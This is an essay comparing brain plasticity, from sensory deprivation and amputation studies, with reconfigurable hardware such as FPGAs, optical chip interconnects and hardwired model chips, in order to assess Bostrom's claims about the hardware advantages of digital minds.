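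In the classic example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for several months. Afterwards, nearly all the neurons they tested in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye, and the kittens saw very poorly through the eye that had been closed. Closing an adult cat's eye had much less effect.

Makin and Krakauer point out that most of the affected neurons in the cortex respond to both eyes in a normal cat, so the open eye needed no new route to them. Its existing connections only had to strengthen while those from the closed eye weakened, although textbooks often describe this as one eye taking over the other's part of the cortex. Researchers who followed individual neurons in mice saw their responses shift towards the open eye and then shift back after the other eye reopened.

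Some effects of early deprivation last. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* reports that when babies are born with dense cataracts, each week of delay in removing them reduces the sharpness of the child's later vision. Makin and Krakauer instead emphasise that children who gain sight as late as age 12 can see something immediately and even fall for common visual illusions. The two findings are compatible if the visual system keeps its general layout without input but loses its fine tuning.

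A brain probably needs to become more stable with age, because a circuit that remains easy to change can also lose what it has learned. A digital mind could avoid this trade-off by saving a copy before each change and restoring it if the change did harm.

### Can one brain area do another's work?

Experiments on newborn ferrets provide striking evidence that the brain's wiring is not fixed. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eye to the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex responded to light. Like visual cortex, it had developed patches of neurons that responded most strongly to edges of a particular tilt, and the connections between the patches resembled those in visual cortex.

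A later experiment tested whether the animals could use the rewired auditory cortex to see. Trained ferrets could still detect lights on the rewired side after researchers destroyed the usual pathway to the visual cortex, but they largely lost this ability when researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

Makin and Krakauer accept these results but do not think they show reorganisation. By their definition, a reorganised area must receive a new kind of input and carry out a computation that it does not perform in a normal brain, and the animal's behaviour must depend on the result. The ferrets had a new input, through surgery that has no natural counterpart. But the animals only had to notice a light, which doesn't require a map of tilted edges. Auditory and visual cortex may detect signals in much the same way, whatever the source. If so, the experiment showed that two similar areas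 can accept each other's input, but did not show whether a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex, could do the same.

Blind people's visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, listen to speech or do mental arithmetic. In one study, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled their errors in reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer find this hard to interpret because the pulses disrupted reading more there than over the area that receives touch from the reading hand, and because the effects of such pulses spread through the brain. They also argue that many "visual" areas keep their original function and only change their source of information. For example, one area responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people and, in blind people, to body shapes they feel with their hands.

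That explanation works less well for language and arithmetic. In *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the visual cortex of people born blind responds more strongly to harder sums and more complex sentences. People with a stronger response also tend to understand complex sentences better. Strengthening a weak input doesn't obviously explain why the response should depend on grammar. But Xiao and colleagues do not claim that these areas have acquired entirely new computations, and the correlation with comprehension can't show that the visual cortex helps people understand the sentences. Both sides accept that the area takes part in unusual activities, and disagree only about whether it does anything in them that it could not have done before.

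Experiments on cats can test causes more directly because researchers can switch off part of the cortex by cooling it. Makin and Krakauer describe an area that hearing cats use to locate sounds. Cooling it didn't affect hearing cats' ability to locate lights, but in deaf cats it largely removed that ability on one side. The area apparently still served to locate things but had begun to use visual information. Cooling the deaf cats' primary auditory cortex had no such effect, while cooling a visual area impaired both deaf and hearing cats. The auditory cortex could add to visual processing but not replace the visual cortex.

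Ordinary learning also changes what brain areas respond to. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* cites studies that scanned schoolchildren repeatedly and found that, as they learned to read, written words began to activate areas that had previously responded most strongly to pictures of tools or limbs. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so the brain is unlikely to have evolved an area for it. But recognising words and recognising tools both involve analysing combinations of shapes, so learning to read may be a good example of how much a brain can do within its existing layout.

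### Scans before and after an amputation

Until the late twentieth century, nearly all neuroscientists believed that the adult nervous system was hardwired, according to *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* (Taub, Uswatte and Mark, 2014). Experiments on monkeys helped change this view. After a monkey lost a finger, the patch of cortex that had received its signals seemed to respond to the neighbouring fingers. Researchers at first thought such shifts could extend only about 2 millimetres, but they later found monkeys in which the whole cortical area for an arm without feeling responded to touches on the face. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* puts the size of that area at 10 to 14 millimetres.

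Makin and Krakauer suspect that the method for drawing brain maps exaggerates these takeovers. Researchers usually label each spot with the body part it responds to most strongly and ignore weaker responses. If a spot responds strongly to the index finger and weakly to the thumb, they label it as index finger. When the index finger's signals stop, they label the same spot as thumb, even though its response to the thumb has not changed.

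An experiment with a temporary nerve block showed that this can happen. After researchers numbed a volunteer's index finger, the map seemed to show that neighbouring fingers had taken over its area. The researchers then redrew the map from the scan taken before the injection, leaving out the index finger. The neighbouring fingers again seemed to have taken over its area, even though the finger had not yet been numbed.

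The ideal way to find out what a permanent loss does is to scan the same people before and after it. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, did this with three adults who were about to lose an arm for medical reasons. They scanned each person twice before the operation and several times afterwards, for up to five years in one case. During the scans before the operation, the participants tapped their fingers. In the later scans, they tried to move the fingers of the missing hand, which they could still feel. They also pursed their lips, because many earlier studies had reported that the face takes over the hand's area of the brain.

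The brain area for the hand hardly changed. The researchers trained a program to tell from brain activity which finger a person was moving, using only scans from before the amputation. On the last scans, it identified movements of the missing fingers with about 90 per cent accuracy in two participants. In the third, whose control of the hand had been poor even before surgery, its accuracy was 67 per cent after five years, still clearly better than chance. The area for the lips did not spread towards the hand's, and it looked much the same in 26 other people who had lost an arm or hand an average of more than 23 years earlier.

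The scan study had only three participants, and the program became somewhat less accurate over time in two of them. The participants also kept sending commands to the missing hand, which may have preserved its map. Other work on amputees has found changes in people who lost a limb as children. Tamar Makin, who wrote the 2023 critique with John Krakauer, also co-wrote the scan study, so the two publications are not independent. By contrast, one small study found a change in the brain's map. Surgeons had moved a tendon in paralysed patients so that a muscle that used to bend the elbow could close the hand, and *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* reports that the brain area controlling the muscle shifted towards the hand's area in the following months.

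On balance, the scans support Bostrom's view of the large-scale layout of an adult brain more strongly than the evidence did when he wrote. But he had less reason to contrast this layout with reconfigurable hardware, because most of what a person learns in a lifetime doesn't require changing the layout.

### Circuits that can become other circuits

The standard kind of reconfigurable hardware is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can change after it leaves the factory. Most of an FPGA consists of small memories called lookup tables. A table with four inputs stores 16 bits, one for each combination of inputs. The inputs serve as an address, and the table outputs the bit at that address.

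To turn the table into an AND gate, an engineer stores a 1 at the address 1111 and a 0 everywhere else. To make it detect an odd number of 1s, the engineer stores a 1 at the eight addresses that contain one or three 1s. Since each of the 16 bits can be 0 or 1, the same table can act as any of

2¹⁶ = 65,536

functions, which is every possible function of four inputs. A grid of wires runs between the tables, and stored bits control the switches that connect one wire to another. Loading a new set of bits into the tables and switches gives the chip a different circuit, although none of its metal has moved.

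This flexibility takes up space on the chip. A fixed AND gate with four inputs needs about ten transistors. A four-input lookup table has 16 memory cells, usually with six transistors each, for a total of 96, and it needs more transistors to select the right bit. The switches and their memory cells often take up more of the chip than the tables do.

In *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, Kuon and Rose (2007) implemented the same designs on an FPGA and as fixed circuits of the same technological generation. For designs that used only lookup tables and simple storage elements, the FPGA needed 35 times the area on average, was three to four times slower, and used about 14 times as much power for switching. Kuon's thesis, *Measuring and Navigating the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, gives a slightly wider range for speed, 3.4 to 4.6 times slower.

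Manufacturers reduce these overheads by adding fixed blocks, such as multipliers and memories, to their FPGAs, which makes the chips less reconfigurable. Kuon and Rose found that designs using such blocks needed as little as 18 times the area of a fixed circuit, and estimated that heavy use of them could bring this below five times.

The gap between an FPGA and a fixed circuit depends on what the circuit does and how engineers designed the fixed version. Kuon and Rose built their fixed circuits from standard blocks. They note that hand-designed circuits tend to be another three to eight times faster, which would make an FPGA roughly 10 to 30 times slower than the best fixed circuit. In later measurements, complete processors ran 18 to 26 times slower on an FPGA than in hand-designed form. For networks that recognise images, Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz found in 2018 that FPGAs were 2.8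 to 6.3 times slower than fixed circuits and needed about nine times the area. An FPGA is therefore worth using only if the available fixed chips suit a task so badly that they waste more than the FPGA does.

### When does reconfiguration pay?

Changing a circuit also takes time. Suppose that a job would take time T on the present circuit, that a better circuit would do it s times as fast, and that reconfiguration takes time R. The change saves time if T/s + R is less than T, or

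T(1 − 1/s) > R.

An FPGA that loads 400 megabytes a second takes 0.1 seconds to load a 40-megabyte configuration. If the new circuit is three times as fast as the old one, switching saves time only on jobs that would take the old circuit more than 0.15 seconds. If the old circuit could finish a job in less than the 0.1 seconds of loading, switching can't save time, however fast the new circuit is. A mind that switched between tasks many times a second would do better with one reasonably good circuit for all of them.

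The figure of 0.1 seconds applies only when a suitable configuration already exists. For a new one, somebody has to design the circuit, and software then has to assign a function to each lookup table and choose the wires that connect them. For a large design, the software step alone often takes hours. Making a new chip takes much longer. The table shows the result of applying the rule to each case, using a typical time of four hours to prepare an FPGA design and a fast time of two months to make a chip.

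| Change | Time needed (R) | Break-even job if 3 times faster | Break-even job if 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load an existing FPGA configuration | 0.1 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| Prepare a new FPGA design | 4 hours | 6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Manufacture a new chip | 2 months | 3 months | 2.2 months |

The rule is too strict for the last two rows if the old hardware can work on the job until the new circuit is ready. The main question is then whether the same kind of work will still need doing at that point.

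Bostrom also imagines a machine that optimises its own hardware. Adrian Thompson tried something like this in 1996 with a program that imitated evolution. It generated random FPGA configurations, tested each on a real chip, and kept and varied the ones that came closest to telling a low tone from a high one. After several thousand generations, it found a very small circuit that did this without a clock. Thompson could not fully explain how the circuit worked. Some of the cells it needed had no obvious connection to the output, and it performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, because it had adapted to the physical quirks of the silicon it evolved on. A machine that optimised its hardware this way could end up with circuits that work on no other chip, which is the weakness Hinton sees in mortal computation.

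### What do AI systems reconfigure?

Most AI models run on GPUs or similar processors, whose circuits are fixed. An operator replaces one model with another by copying different weights into memory. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each is 16 gigabytes, which a fast connection can transfer in less than a second. The new model may have a different number of layers or handle a different kind of data, but the processor performs the same basic operations for both.

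Some models also use different weights for different words. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many groups of weights, and a small network selects a few of them for every token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. In effect, the network changes from token to token without any change to the circuits it runs on.

FPGAs have been used in AI mainly where speed mattered and the designs were still changing. Microsoft put them in its servers in the 2010s and used them to run neural networks for its Bing search engine. They could answer single requests quickly, without waiting to collect a batch, and Microsoft's engineers could create 8-bit and 9-bit number formats that no fixed processor supported at the time. Fixed processors have since gained circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which removed much of the benefit of custom formats. In 2023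 Microsoft announced its own fixed AI chip. FPGAs remain essential in particle physics. The first stage of the trigger at the CMS detector consists largely of FPGAs because it has to decide within microseconds and the physicists keep revising its rules.

Google reconfigures its hardware at a much larger scale by changing the links between chips. Its fourth-generation AI supercomputer has 4,096 chips in 64 blocks. The cables within each block are fixed, but the optical fibres between blocks pass through switches with tiny mirrors. Tilting a mirror sends the light from one fibre into a different one, so operators can join the blocks in a new pattern within milliseconds.

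This helps when parts break. Suppose each block is out of order 2 per cent of the time and a job needs 48 blocks. If the cables tied the job to 48 particular blocks, all of them would be working only 38 per cent of the time (0.98⁴⁸). With the switches, the job can use any 48 of the 64 blocks, and that many are almost always available. The switches also let engineers match the pattern of links to the model. Google's engineers reported in 2023 that a better pattern, together with a better division of the model among the chips, made one language model train 2.3 times as fast. The optical equipment made up less than 5 per cent of the system's cost.

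Google's system can change its long-range links in milliseconds, but the wiring inside each chip never changes. An adult brain keeps the same long-range links but constantly adjusts the small connections at their ends.

### A chip for a single model

The Canadian startup Taalas builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory, but the weights can't be changed as they can on other systems. Its first chip, HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. Taalas says that the chip produces more than 17,000 tokens a second for each user and has 53 billion transistors. That is under seven transistors per weight, including those used for arithmetic, whereas a single bit of fast on-chip memory normally takes six.

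Specialisation has large advantages, according to the company's figures. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) describes HC1 as about ten times as fast as a chip from Cerebras, one of the fastest competitors, with a tenth of the power consumption and a twentieth of the cost to build. These comparisons still need independent confirmation. The chip also stores the weights coarsely, in 3 or 6 bits each, as Willison (2026) notes in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, so its answers may be worse than the original model's.

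A chip of this size holds only 8 billion weights, while the largest models have around a trillion. Wccftech's *this new ai chipmaker taalas hard wires ai models into silicon* reports Taalas's claim that 30 chips can run DeepSeek's R1 model at 12,000 tokens a second. Each chip would have to hold about 22 billion of R1's 671 billion weights, nearly three times as many as HC1 holds, so the claim must refer to a denser design.

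Users cannot replace HC1's model with a software update. They need a new chip, which takes about two months to make, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a Russian news report. Some flexibility remains, because CNX Software adds that users can change the length of the context and attach low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller tables, so that the model uses

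W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. Users can adjust these to give the model a new style or speciality, but probably not to make a weak model strong.

Taking two months to make a chip may be fast enough. Claude Opus 3 stayed in service for 22 months, so such a chip could have run it for most of that time. The processor company AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas, and the Russian report says that it has completed the purchase for up to $2.9 billion. AMD plans to combine the technology with its GPUs. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports in *Nvidia'dan 48 kat daha hızlı! AMD, yapay zeka modellerini silikona taşıyor* that AMD expects GPUs to keep most of the AI market because they can run new models. The industry evidently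 values flexibility, but it pays for fixed circuits that can run different software.

### What does rewiring add to software?

A fixed processor can compute anything that an FPGA can, given enough time and memory. New circuits can make a digital mind faster or reduce its energy use, but they can't give it an ability that new software couldn't. A brain has to alter its connections to learn, whereas a digital mind can learn by changing weights stored in ordinary memory.

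Software can change a digital mind's architecture too. Bostrom's list of software advantages mentions experimentally adding neurons to one area of an emulated cortex. An adult brain can't rebuild itself in this way, but a programmer could do it to an emulation without changing the chip. Most of the contrast he draws between fixed brains and adaptable machines therefore belongs under the editability of software, and including it under hardware as well would count it twice.

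The remaining benefit from hardware is greater efficiency, and the gain could still be large. If a special circuit does a job with a tenth of the energy, the same electricity can support ten times as many copies of a mind. But a digital mind doesn't need reconfigurable chips to get this benefit. Sotala points out that it can move to more powerful hardware, and it could also move to a more suitable kind. A data centre with several types of fixed chip could send each job to the type that does it best, avoiding the larger area, lower speed and higher power use of an FPGA. Reconfigurable circuits are the better choice for work that no existing chip does well and that changes too often to justify a new one.

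GPUs are best at multiplying large, regular tables of numbers, but most of a brain's neurons are silent at any moment, and each connects to thousands of others in an irregular pattern. Circuits designed for brain emulation might therefore run a faithful upload much more efficiently than GPUs, and engineers could keep revising the circuits on FPGAs while still learning how much detail an emulation needs. The upload would run faster or use less electricity, but its mental abilities would stay the same unless somebody also changed the emulated brain.

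A brain's synapses adjust while the animal goes about its life, without an engineer designing the changes or any need to stop working. Neither FPGAs nor most AI systems can yet match this kind of flexibility. Most AI models work with frozen weights, and networks that keep learning can lose the ability to learn. Faster reconfiguration would not solve that problem, because the hard part is knowing which connections to change.
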